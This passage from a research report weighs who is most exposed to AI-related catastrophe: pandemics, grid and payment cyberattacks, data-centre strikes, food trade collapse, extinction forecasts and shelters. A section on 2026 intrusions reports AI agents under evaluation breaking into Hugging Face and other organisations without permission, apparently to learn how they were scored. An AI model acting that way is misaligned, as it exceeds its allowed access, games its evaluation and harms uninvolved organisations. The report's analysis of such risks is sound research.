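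The order in which countries got Covid vaccines fits much better with the view that poor people are more exposed. Britain began its vaccination campaign in December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery, to Ghana, in late February 2021. By the end of that year, rich countries were giving people third doses, while about nine in ten people in low-income countries had not had a first. Rich countries had ordered early and paid in advance, and some of them made the vaccines. As a result, many healthy 25-year-olds in Europe were vaccinated before elderly nurses in Africa, who were at much greater risk.

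People's jobs also affected their risk from COVID-19. Office workers could often stay at home, but nurses, care workers, bus drivers, cooks and meat packers could not. In England and Wales, men who worked as security guards or care workers died of COVID-19 at well above the average rate for men of working age. People in these jobs often have low pay and crowded housing, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the work itself.

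Some jobs put workers at risk in a pandemic whatever they earn. An intensive care doctor is well paid but spends the day with infected patients, and in early 2020 many hospitals ran short of masks and gowns. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic, a banker in Zurich and the nurse who treated him would have the same government and hospital, but the nurse might well be more exposed. National averages don't show these differences between people in the same country.

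COVID-19 also casts doubt on scoring state capacity in advance. Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for outbreaks, useful for their assessment of Australia. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, and the death rate was much higher than in Canada, Germany or Japan. Countries with high scores did not generally report lower death rates.

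That comparison is a little unfair to the index, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths more carefully. The scores look better after adjusting for both. Still, an index can measure whether a country has laboratories and a plan, but not whether its leaders will follow the plan or its people will believe them. Trust in government and in other people seems to have helped some countries keep infections down. Geography helped others. New Zealand, an island country, closed its borders and kept most of the virus out until people had vaccines.

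So state capacity probably did protect people, but income and preparedness scores are rough measures of it. A payment scheme that relied on either would give too little to some people in rich, badly governed countries and too much to some in poor countries that coped well.

### A pathogen that somebody designed

Neither pandemic was an attack, whereas someone who built a pathogen with AI's help could choose where to release it. They might well choose the airports and financial centres of rich countries, as the AI in *AI 2027* chooses major cities. People in an isolated village might then be safer at first than people in Zurich.

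The designer of a pathogen might also remove some of the advantages that rich countries had in earlier pandemics. Good nutrition and antibiotics help when a weakened patient would otherwise die of pneumonia, but they might do little against a virus built to kill healthy adults. Existing drugs and vaccines might also fail if the designer had tested the pathogen against them.

Suppose, though, that people in developing countries kept the vulnerability of 1.2 from Murray and colleagues' estimate, and people in rich countries kept theirs of 0.2. Both figures could arithmetically hold until the average fatality rate reached about 83%, when everyone in developing countries and about 17% of people in rich countries would be dead. In practice the gap would probably narrow long before that, because hospitals in rich countries would fill up and their staff would fall ill or stay at home.

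Rich countries' best remaining advantage would be speed, because they have more laboratories to identify the pathogen, more factories to make a vaccine, and more money to buy the first doses. How much this helped would depend on how fast the disease spread. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test, even though several companies started work within weeks. If a designed virus took two years to reach most people, a rich country might vaccinate nearly everyone in time while a poor one waited, and the gap in deaths could be wider than in 1918. But if it took two months, most people in both countries would be exposed to the virus before they could get a vaccine.

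## The case that people who depend on digital systems are more exposed

Wealth could raise a person's exposure to an AI-enabled cyberattack. Cyberattacks harm people mostly through the machines they depend on, and rich people usually depend on more machines, whereas a designed pathogen could infect anyone who breathed it in. If a cyberattack shut down power grids and computer networks for months, a banker in Zurich would soon be in trouble, while a family that grew its own food might at first notice only that its phones had stopped working.

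### Life without power

A modern city stores little of what it uses. Supermarkets restock every day or two, using software to place orders and lorries that refuel at electric pumps. Many customers carry no cash. Tall buildings need pumps to get water to the upper floors. Hospitals have generators, but usually only enough fuel for days, and a generator is little help if a cyberattack has also locked the patient records. In 2017 WannaCry, a piece of malicious software that was crude by today's standards, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments.

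A family that can feed itself has less to lose from the attack, but its life may still be dangerous, for example because it lives hours from a hospital. It already faces that danger, and the attack adds little to it. A claim to compensation for AI risk depends on the danger that AI adds.

Digital dependence and wealth don't always go together. A shopkeeper in Nairobi may take most of her payments by phone and have no savings to live on if the network fails. A rich retiree in the countryside might have solar panels, a well and a full pantry. The people in most danger would be those who depend on digital systems and have nothing to fall back on, and some of them are poor.

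The length of the failure also matters greatly. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how five kinds of infrastructure depend on one another, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. They predict that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt the food supply, but that sharing food fairly might prevent famine. They also considered a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage the grid itself. If recovery took a year, widespread famine could follow. The banker, who depends on the grid, might therefore go hungry for some weeks in a short failure, but he might die if it lasted much longer.

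### What 272 experts thought

The survey of experts by Saeri and colleagues gives this view some support. It was a Delphi study, in which researchers ask a panel the same questions several times and show everyone the panel's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three. The panel considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

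The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy and seven kinds of actor were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. The information sector, which includes telecommunications and data processing, had median ratings of 4 to 5 for disinformation and loss of privacy. National security had similar ratings for weapons and cyberattacks. Agriculture and accommodation were among the least vulnerable, with medians of 2 to 3.

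Among the actors, the experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI decisions even if they don't use AI themselves) highest, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. They rated companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data lowest, with a median of 2 for most risks, but not for weapons and cyberattacks.

These ratings support the view that digital dependence is dangerous, but partly because the researchers' definition of vulnerability includes dependence on AI. Other things being equal, a bank that runs on AI would therefore count as more vulnerable than a farm that doesn't. One participant described the most vulnerable sectors as those where AI is "deeply embedded in critical decision-making". That is a reasonable guess about where AI failures will begin, but it is less useful for predicting who would die in a pandemic that someone designed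 with AI's help, because the virus would infect people whether or not they used computers.

The categories are also broad. Agriculture is grouped with mining, construction and manufacturing, so its low rating covers both a subsistence farm and a car factory. Power companies are grouped with shops and transport, so the grid has no separate rating. "Affected stakeholder" could describe almost anyone, including the girl and the banker. The published ratings are by sector and actor, not by country or income, so they can't show whether a Swiss bank customer is in more danger than a farmer in Niger. Of the panellists who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America and two were from Africa. A larger African group might have judged the effects of a cyberattack on farmers differently.

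A sector and the people who depend on it can be vulnerable to different degrees. One participant said that a bank using biased AI is vulnerable, but a person who is refused a loan is more so. Many of the 24 risks, such as loss of privacy, would also kill few people directly. So although the survey is decent evidence that experts expect trouble in digital sectors, it only weakly indicates whose lives are at risk.

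### Harvests without fertiliser or fuel

Farming provides more direct evidence, because almost everyone's survival depends on it and rich countries farm with far more machinery and chemicals than poor ones. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests would change if electrical grids failed worldwide. It lists four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. AI could plausibly help someone bring about the last two.

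The researchers studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. They fitted a statistical model to data from small squares of farmland around the world, relating yields to fertiliser and manure, pesticides, irrigation and machinery while accounting for climate and soil. They then modelled the loss of inputs that depend on industry. In the first year, farmers would still have fuel for their tractors and about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticide, but no electric irrigation pumps. After that, they would have only manure, draft animals and whatever water they could move without power.

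Worldwide yields fell by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35% to 48% in later years. The average losses by continent were roughly as follows:

| Continent | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 26% on average over both periods | little different |
| Asia | 32% on average over both periods | little different |
| Europe | 25% | 44% |
| South America | 25% | 44% |
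| North America | 30% | 48% |
| Oceania | 30% | 48% |

Some intensively farmed areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose up to 75% of their crop yields. A farmer who has never used fertiliser loses nothing when factories stop making it, but a farmer in Iowa loses his supply and may also be unable to work his land without a tractor or replace the hybrid seed he buys every year.

The gap between continents is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Moersdorf and colleagues had to drop many African grid squares for lack of data, and their model is poor at predicting yields that are already very low, so it may miss losses on the poorest farms. Some places also fare much worse than the averages. In the Nile region, for example, corn yields fall sharply in the first year. The model leaves out seed supplies, crop varieties and whether farmers know how to work without machines. The researchers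 think most of the missing factors would make the losses larger. Seeds and lost skills seem likely to matter most where farming is industrial.

This worst case would require an attacker to disable grids all over the world, which use different equipment and software, and keep them disabled for more than a year. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks on power systems have so far been limited in scope. If an attack disabled only some grids, other countries could send fuel, fertiliser and engineers.

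### When payments stop

A city with plenty of food and electricity would still be in trouble if nobody could pay for anything. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major financial payments system. They estimated that the attack would reduce world output by $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. They gave the mildest version a 3.3% chance of happening within five years and the worst a 0.12% chance. The scenario doesn't specifically involve AI, but the losses in all three versions exceed the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues set for a catastrophe.

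North America would lose about $1,128 billion, Europe $962 billion and Africa $42 billion. The United States and Canada have roughly 380 million people and Africa has roughly 1.5 billion, so the loss per person would be about a hundred times as large in North America (around $3,000) as in Africa (around $28).

Most of that gap exists because North Americans have more money to lose. Annual output at the time was roughly $30 trillion in North America and $3 trillion in Africa, so the losses equal about 3.8% of a year's output in North America and 1.4% in Africa, less than a threefold difference. For someone living on $2 a day, $28 is two weeks' income. The dollar totals therefore don't show that a payment failure endangers North Americans more than Africans, let alone a hundred times more.

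Lloyd's also has a financial interest in the subject, since its market handles over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums. That is a reason for some caution about the estimated total loss, though probably less about its split between regions.

### The intrusions of 2026

Some AI systems have already broken into computers without permission. In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

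People who depend on digital systems might be the first victims of an AI that escaped control. An agent confined to computer networks could do little damage to a well, but it could reach a bank or a software company. Hugging Face, for example, is very close to AI development, and nearly everything it owns is online.

But the agents' choice of target depended heavily on the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, so they went where they might learn that. An agent with another task might have gone somewhere else. Reported incidents are also a biased sample, because a company with a good security team is likely to notice an intrusion and report it, while a small hospital in a poor country might never find out. And breaking into a website is very different from causing deaths. These incidents show that AI agents can reach connected organisations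 quickly, but they are little help in predicting who would be hurt worst if an attack spread to power, water or food.

### Data centres as targets

Living near the data centres where AI runs could expose people to physical attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to building superintelligence would alarm its rivals so much that they would sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage might start with spying and cyberattacks and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. They suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

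On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Iran was at war and wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that one landed near the third site, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did computing for the American military. Amazon wouldn't comment on that claim.

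The effects went well beyond the military. Amazon divides each of its regions into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. The businesses that reported disruption included several of the country's largest banks, two payment firms and a ride and delivery service, according to Tom's Hardware. A person in Dubai with no connection to either army could have trouble paying for a taxi because her bank used the same cloud provider as one of them.

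The strikes show that states will treat data centres as military targets, but they are not evidence that such attacks would kill many people. Data centres employ few people for their size. Even if an enemy struck 100 of them and each strike killed 1,000 workers and neighbours, which seems high, the 100,000 deaths would be a tenth of the million that Saeri and colleagues use as a threshold. The greater danger is that strikes between nuclear powers would escalate into a general war, which would endanger people in the countries racing to build AI whether or not they lived near a data centre.

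Distance protects people from explosions but not from digital attacks. AP contrasts the Gulf strikes, whose effects were local and limited, with earlier software failures at Amazon that caused outages around the world. If a digital attack destroyed the data on a server in Virginia, a clinic in Lima that kept its records there would lose them, and so would a clinic next door to the server. Someone who lived beside the server but did everything on paper would lose nothing. So a scheme that paid more to everyone living near a data centre would miss most of the people who would be hurt if the data centre failed.

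### Grid operators, soldiers and AI laboratory staff

Nurses would be especially exposed in a pandemic, and people in other jobs would be especially exposed in other catastrophes. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled parts of the grid. The operators were in no physical danger. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

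Repair work becomes much more dangerous when the attacker also has missiles. Russian strikes have killed Ukrainian power workers, some while repairing earlier damage. A purely digital attack could still hurt line crews, who might have to work long shifts near high-voltage equipment when they can't trust the software that shows whether a line is live. Unlike the banker, they couldn't leave the city, because everyone else would need them.

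The case that soldiers are unusually exposed is stronger. The experts' high rating for national security refers to the armed forces, and one participant noted that the military is both a target for AI-enabled attacks and a place where AI failures could set off a wider crisis. If a race to build AI led to war, soldiers would be among the first to die. Many armies protect their troops well, with medical care, protective suits and early vaccines, but the danger varies greatly within an army. An officer who runs a cyber unit from an office may be safer than most civilians, while a conscript facing autonomous drones may be poor, badly equipped and unable to resign. The conscript's situation is as much evidence that poverty increases exposure as that technology does.

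The experts rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable (medians of 3 to 4), but mainly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Developers could also be in physical danger. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 to set back Iran's nuclear programme, and a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might consider killing the rival's AI researchers.

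Even so, researchers at AI laboratories have a weaker claim to compensation than these dangers suggest. Bostrom and colleagues' principle applies to people endangered by someone else's activity. A researcher chose the job, knows more about the risk than almost anyone, can resign, and often owns part of the company. The same isn't true of the guards and cleaners at a data centre, who would be in the building if a drone hit it.

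### Faster repairs

Rich societies depend more on digital systems, but they can also repair them faster. Lloyd's notes that each country's recovery time would depend on its resilience, its exposure and the structure of its economy. If the power came back within a week, most of the banker's extra danger would disappear.

Long blackouts have also been hard on poor people. Hurricane Maria cut off power across Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some customers waited almost a year to get it back. The official estimate is 2,975 excess deaths over the following five months, with a larger increase in poorer municipalities. The storm did a lot of other damage, so the blackout didn't cause all of those deaths. But poverty evidently didn't protect people by making them less dependent on electricity. Poor people with diabetes still needed to refrigerate their insulin, and they had less money for a generator.

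If an attack destroyed equipment, repairs could take much longer. Moersdorf and colleagues report that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. After worldwide damage, the few factories that make them would have far more orders than they could fill. Rich countries would probably get theirs first, as they did with Covid vaccines.

The Gulf strikes are a partial exception. The Emirates and Amazon are both rich, yet Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the damaged data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September. One reason may be that rebuilding makes little sense while the sites remain targets. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub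 in Bahrain* (2026). But Amazon's customers didn't have to wait for repairs. Amazon told them to move their computing to other regions, which a large bank can do. Wealth helped mostly by letting customers replace the computing they had lost, which would not have worked if the attack had hit data centres everywhere.

### Imported food

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) applied Moersdorf and colleagues' crop estimates for the later years to food trade data. They estimated that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. For wheat, the typical loss would be 20% to 30%, but some African and European countries would lose 40% to 60%. Countries whose own harvests fell least could not make up the difference, because farms that use little fertiliser seldom produce much to export.

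These figures may be optimistic for importers, because the model assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 30% cuts its exports by 30%. A government with hungry voters would be more likely to feed them first and export what remained, if anything. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one export ban could lead to others, as countries keep their food for fear of being unable to import any.

Suppose one country grows twice as much food as it needs and loses 48% of its harvest, the figure for North America. If it stops exporting, it still has 104% of what it needs. Another country grows 80% of the food it needs and imports the rest. If it loses 26% of its harvest, the figure for Africa, and all of its imports, it has only 59% of what it needs, so it starves despite its smaller crop loss. Exporters can also eat the corn and soybeans they normally feed to animals, although they would still have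 to get the food to their cities without much fuel.

Even the girl in the Azerbaijani village may eat bread made from foreign wheat, because her country buys a lot of it from Russia. Her income isn't enough to tell us how badly she would fare, which depends on details such as whether her family grows enough to eat and whether its water comes from a pump. A poor family in Cairo would probably be in more danger than either the girl or the banker, because it has no land and little money saved, gets its water through city pipes, and lives in Egypt, one of the countries that would lose the most imported wheat.

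## How much of the risk is extinction risk

Extinction would kill both the girl and the banker, so the inequality in their total exposure depends on how much of the risk is extinction risk. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the only numbers available are forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The most useful forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for correctly predicting what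 other participants would forecast.

A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant that AI killed more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. That allows for a few survivors, but they would be less than one in a million of today's population. The median forecasts (the middle ones, if all are put in order) were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
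|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the two groups differed much less on how much of the risk of catastrophe was extinction risk, which was a quarter for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

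### Splitting a person's chance of death

Extinction is a catastrophe, so the experts' 12% risk of catastrophe includes their 3% risk of extinction. The other 9 percentage points, three quarters of the total, are the risk of a catastrophe that some people survive.

Extinction accounts for a quarter of the probability of catastrophe but a larger share of the average person's risk of death, because it kills everyone, while a survivable catastrophe kills only some people. If survivable catastrophes kill 25% of humanity on average, their 9% probability adds 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 percentage points to the average person's chance of death. Extinction adds 3 points, which is 57% of the 5.25% total.

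The 25% is a guess, because the forecasts show only that each catastrophe would kill more than 10%. Extinction's share of the average person's risk by 2100 changes a lot with this number:

| Average death toll of survivable catastrophes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity | 77% | 68% |
| 25% | 57% | 46% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |

Extinction's share of the risk also depends on the date. If catastrophes short of extinction kill 25% of people, extinction accounts for about a fifth of the risk up to 2030 on the experts' figures and about 4% on the superforecasters'. An 80-year-old who is unlikely to live past 2035 is therefore exposed mainly to catastrophes that some people would survive. His total risk depends more on his money and his government than a ten-year-old's does.

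These shares probably understate how much of the risk people face equally, because the "survivable" catastrophes include some that kill almost everyone. Suppose that 2 of the experts' 9 percentage points are for catastrophes that kill 95% of people, and the other 7 are for catastrophes that kill 15%. Extinction then accounts for about half of the average person's risk. But people's chances of dying can hardly differ when 95% of them die, so if those catastrophes are grouped with extinction, about 82% of the risk is equal or nearly so.

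### From a 30-fold gap to a 3-fold gap

Extinction risk makes people's total exposure less unequal than their exposure to survivable catastrophes. A person's chance of death is:

**chance of extinction + (chance of a survivable catastrophe × average death toll × vulnerability)**

Suppose vulnerability to survivable catastrophes ranges from 0.1 to 3, so that the worst-placed person is 30 times as likely to die in one as the best-placed person. On the experts' figures, with a 25% death toll:

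- The best-placed person's chance of death is 3 + (2.25 × 0.1), or about 3.2%.
- The worst-placed person's is 3 + (2.25 × 3), or 9.75%.

The 30-fold gap shrinks to 3-fold. On the superforecasters' figures, it shrinks only to 4-fold, because they thought extinction made up less of the risk.

The range from 0.1 to 3 is invented, but gaps with some evidence behind them also shrink once extinction risk is included. Murray and colleagues' estimates for a pandemic like that of 1918 implied a vulnerability of 1.2 in developing countries and 0.2 in rich ones. If those figures held for every survivable catastrophe, the average person's chance of death would be 5.7% in a developing country and 3.45% in a rich one, so a sixfold gap in vulnerability would become a gap of about 1.7 to 1 in the overall risk of death.

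A person's vulnerability probably wouldn't be the same in every catastrophe, which narrows the gap further. If pandemics and blackouts caused equal numbers of deaths, the girl's vulnerabilities of 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other would average 1, as would the banker's. Someone would have an overall vulnerability of 3 only if they were badly placed for nearly every hazard, as a poor family might be in a crowded city that imports its food and has a weak government.

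Extinction risk shrinks the ratio between people's risks but not the difference. The worst-placed person in the example is still about 6.5 percentage points more likely to die than the best-placed one. A government deciding whom to vaccinate would care about that difference and could ignore extinction risk. Exposure-proportional shares depend on the ratio, so extinction risk does affect them.

### Which events count as AI catastrophes

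Superforecasters thought that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 for nuclear catastrophes and one in 80 for engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants may have rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

Because the proportions differ so much, it matters whether a pandemic designed with AI's help counts as an AI catastrophe. It does in this report, but participants may have counted it as an engineered pandemic, which the organisers asked about in a separate survey. The largest correction this could justify assumes that every engineered pandemic they had in mind would involve AI, and that they left all of them out of their AI forecasts. Adding them in would lower extinction's share of the risk from 46% to 38% on the superforecasters'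 figures, which isn't a very large change.

The tournament's AI catastrophes also exclude those that would kill less than 10% of humanity, whereas Saeri and colleagues used a threshold of a million deaths. Smaller catastrophes are probably more likely, but each adds little to the average person's risk. For example, a 10% chance of an event that kills 80 million people adds 0.1 percentage points, which would raise the total by about 2% on the experts' figures and about 12% on the superforecasters'. It could add much more to the risk of people in the places where such an event happened.

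### How far to trust the split

Subtracting the median chance of extinction from the median chance of catastrophe gives only a rough estimate of the chance of a survivable catastrophe. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 12% and 40%, and the chance of extinction at 3%, 1% and 38%. The medians are 12% and 3%, as in the tournament, and subtracting them gives 9%. But the experts' own estimates for a survivable catastrophe are 2%, 11% and 2%, with a median of 2%. If such a catastrophe kills 25% of people, extinction makes up 86%, 27% and 99% of the average person's risk on the experts' own estimates, while the medians give 57%.

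The answer also changes if one trusts some forecasters more than others. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts. These people thought catastrophe less likely than their colleagues did, and extinction much less likely. The table again assumes a 25% death toll:

| Forecasts for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction's share of average risk | What a 30-fold gap becomes |
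|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% | 57% | 3-fold |
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 46% | 4-fold |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% | 26% | 7-fold |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% | 17% | 11-fold |

Five experts is a very small sample, and being good at guessing colleagues' answers may have little to do with being right about 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another, which could just mean they had talked to each other a lot. The last two rows therefore give only weak support for lowering extinction's share, though they are a good reason not to treat 57% as settled.

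The experts may not have been typical either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures appear in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The same discussion describes a related survey of the public, in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages.

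An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could distort the split, because extinction is the less likely of the two events and people seem to find very small probabilities especially hard to express.

### Forecasts since 2022

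Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their answers suggest that later progress should have raised their estimates. When the organisers asked them in a survey after the tournament to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters who responded put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%.

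A higher chance of extinction doesn't by itself make exposure more equal. If extinction and survivable catastrophes both became four times as likely, extinction's share of the total risk would stay the same.

Discussion has done little to narrow the gap between forecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument during the tournament barely moved either side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or any collapse lasting at least a million years.

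Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they disagreed about, among other things, whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. When the researchers asked about a somewhat less extreme outcome, the sceptics' median estimate rose about eightfold, to 1%, while the worried group's rose only to 32%. So the people who thought AI most dangerous also tended to think that most of the danger was extinction. Exposure would be nearly equal on their view and much less equal on the sceptics' view.

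Newer surveys don't yet provide a better split. The 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. But a $100 billion loss counted as catastrophic, so we can infer little about deaths from these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, both from any source and directly from AI. This updates one of the two numbers needed for the calculation, which also requires the same forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction.

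Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, but those questions covered less than three years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, points out that no good evidence shows whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, and concludes that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable.

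### Catastrophes that happen slowly

Some catastrophes would fit neither of the tournament's categories. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers how AI harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, and lower wages could make one another worse until together they caused a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that people can still keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions rule out the sudden takeover that the case for equal exposure relies on. Bales claims only that such a chain of crises is plausible enough to study, not that it is the most likely future.

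The tournament's five-year window could exclude a slow disaster. If one killed 1.5% of humanity every year for 20 years, about 26% of people would die. But no more than about 7% would die in any five-year period, so it would not meet the forecasters' definition of a catastrophe. Adding such disasters to the forecasts would increase the survivable part of the risk, and probably the part that is unevenly distributed.

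Each crisis in a chain could also leave people more vulnerable to the next. Suppose a man loses his job to automation, then loses his savings in a cyberattack on his bank. When a pandemic follows, he can't afford to stay at home or buy medicine. A measurement taken before the first crisis would underestimate his vulnerability by the third. Richer people could lose their jobs and savings too, but they would usually have more left to fall back on. This suggests that crises in sequence would harm people more unequally than the same crises happening separately.

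Bales is concerned with existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. The term also covers a permanent dictatorship and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, although Grey and Segerie note that an unrecoverable collapse has been judged extremely unlikely. Most collapses would therefore count as survivable catastrophes, however terrible for the people in them.

The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 follow-up agreed much more about the long term. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the sceptics spread their 30% over the whole period. If they had spread it evenly, only about 2 percentage points would fall before 2100, when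 most of today's children could still be alive. The rest is a danger to people who haven't been born, so it is weak evidence of how exposed anyone is now.

### Forecasts that would settle it

For a better estimate, each forecaster would need to give the chance of extinction and the chance of AI catastrophes that kill more than, for example, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of people. Researchers could then work out each forecaster's split between extinction and smaller catastrophes before taking a median, and would no longer have to guess the average death toll. They should ask about deaths over 20 years as well as five, so that slow disasters count.

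Forecasters should also estimate the risk from each cause separately. Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) did something close to this when they estimated the chance that each of various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. The same method could produce separate forecasts for an AI takeover, an AI-enabled pandemic and a cyberattack on power grids, which would each kill different people.

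Even these forecasts would show only how much of the risk could be unequal. To learn how unequal it is, researchers would have to ask who would die. They might ask, for instance, how death rates in the poorest and richest fifths of countries would compare if an AI-enabled pandemic killed 10% of humanity. Similar rates would support the view that exposure is equal, even if extinction were very unlikely. If the rate were ten times as high in the poorest fifth, that view could be roughly right only if extinction made up most of the risk.

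## Whether shelters, remote land and money protect people

Rich people can try to survive a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone, usually by buying an underground shelter, a house in a remote country, or both. Neither would protect them for long against a hostile superintelligence that controlled the surface. How much they would help against other hazards depends on the type of hazard and how long it lasts.

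The Texas builder Ron Hubbard charges from $20,000 to several million dollars for a shelter, with an average of $500,000, according to Mendoza (2024) in *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now*. Hubbard told Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that $500,000 buys eight or nine rooms, including a kitchen, a decontamination room and a battery room.

### Filtered air against a pathogen

A good biological shelter has a fan that pushes filtered air in, which keeps the pressure higher inside than outside. Air then flows out through any cracks and carries germs away. US government guidance, *CBR Threat protection* (2020), puts these rooms in Class 1. A Class 2 room also filters its air but has little or no extra pressure, so contaminated air can seep in.

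Hubbard's more elaborate bunkers can supply filtered air for 30 days. That would outlast a cloud of poison gas, but in a pandemic it could run out long before a vaccine was ready. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop.

The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn has designed a cheaper shelter to last a year. He is mainly worried about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they might persist in soil and dust. Horn thinks AI will be able to create such organisms within five to ten years, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*

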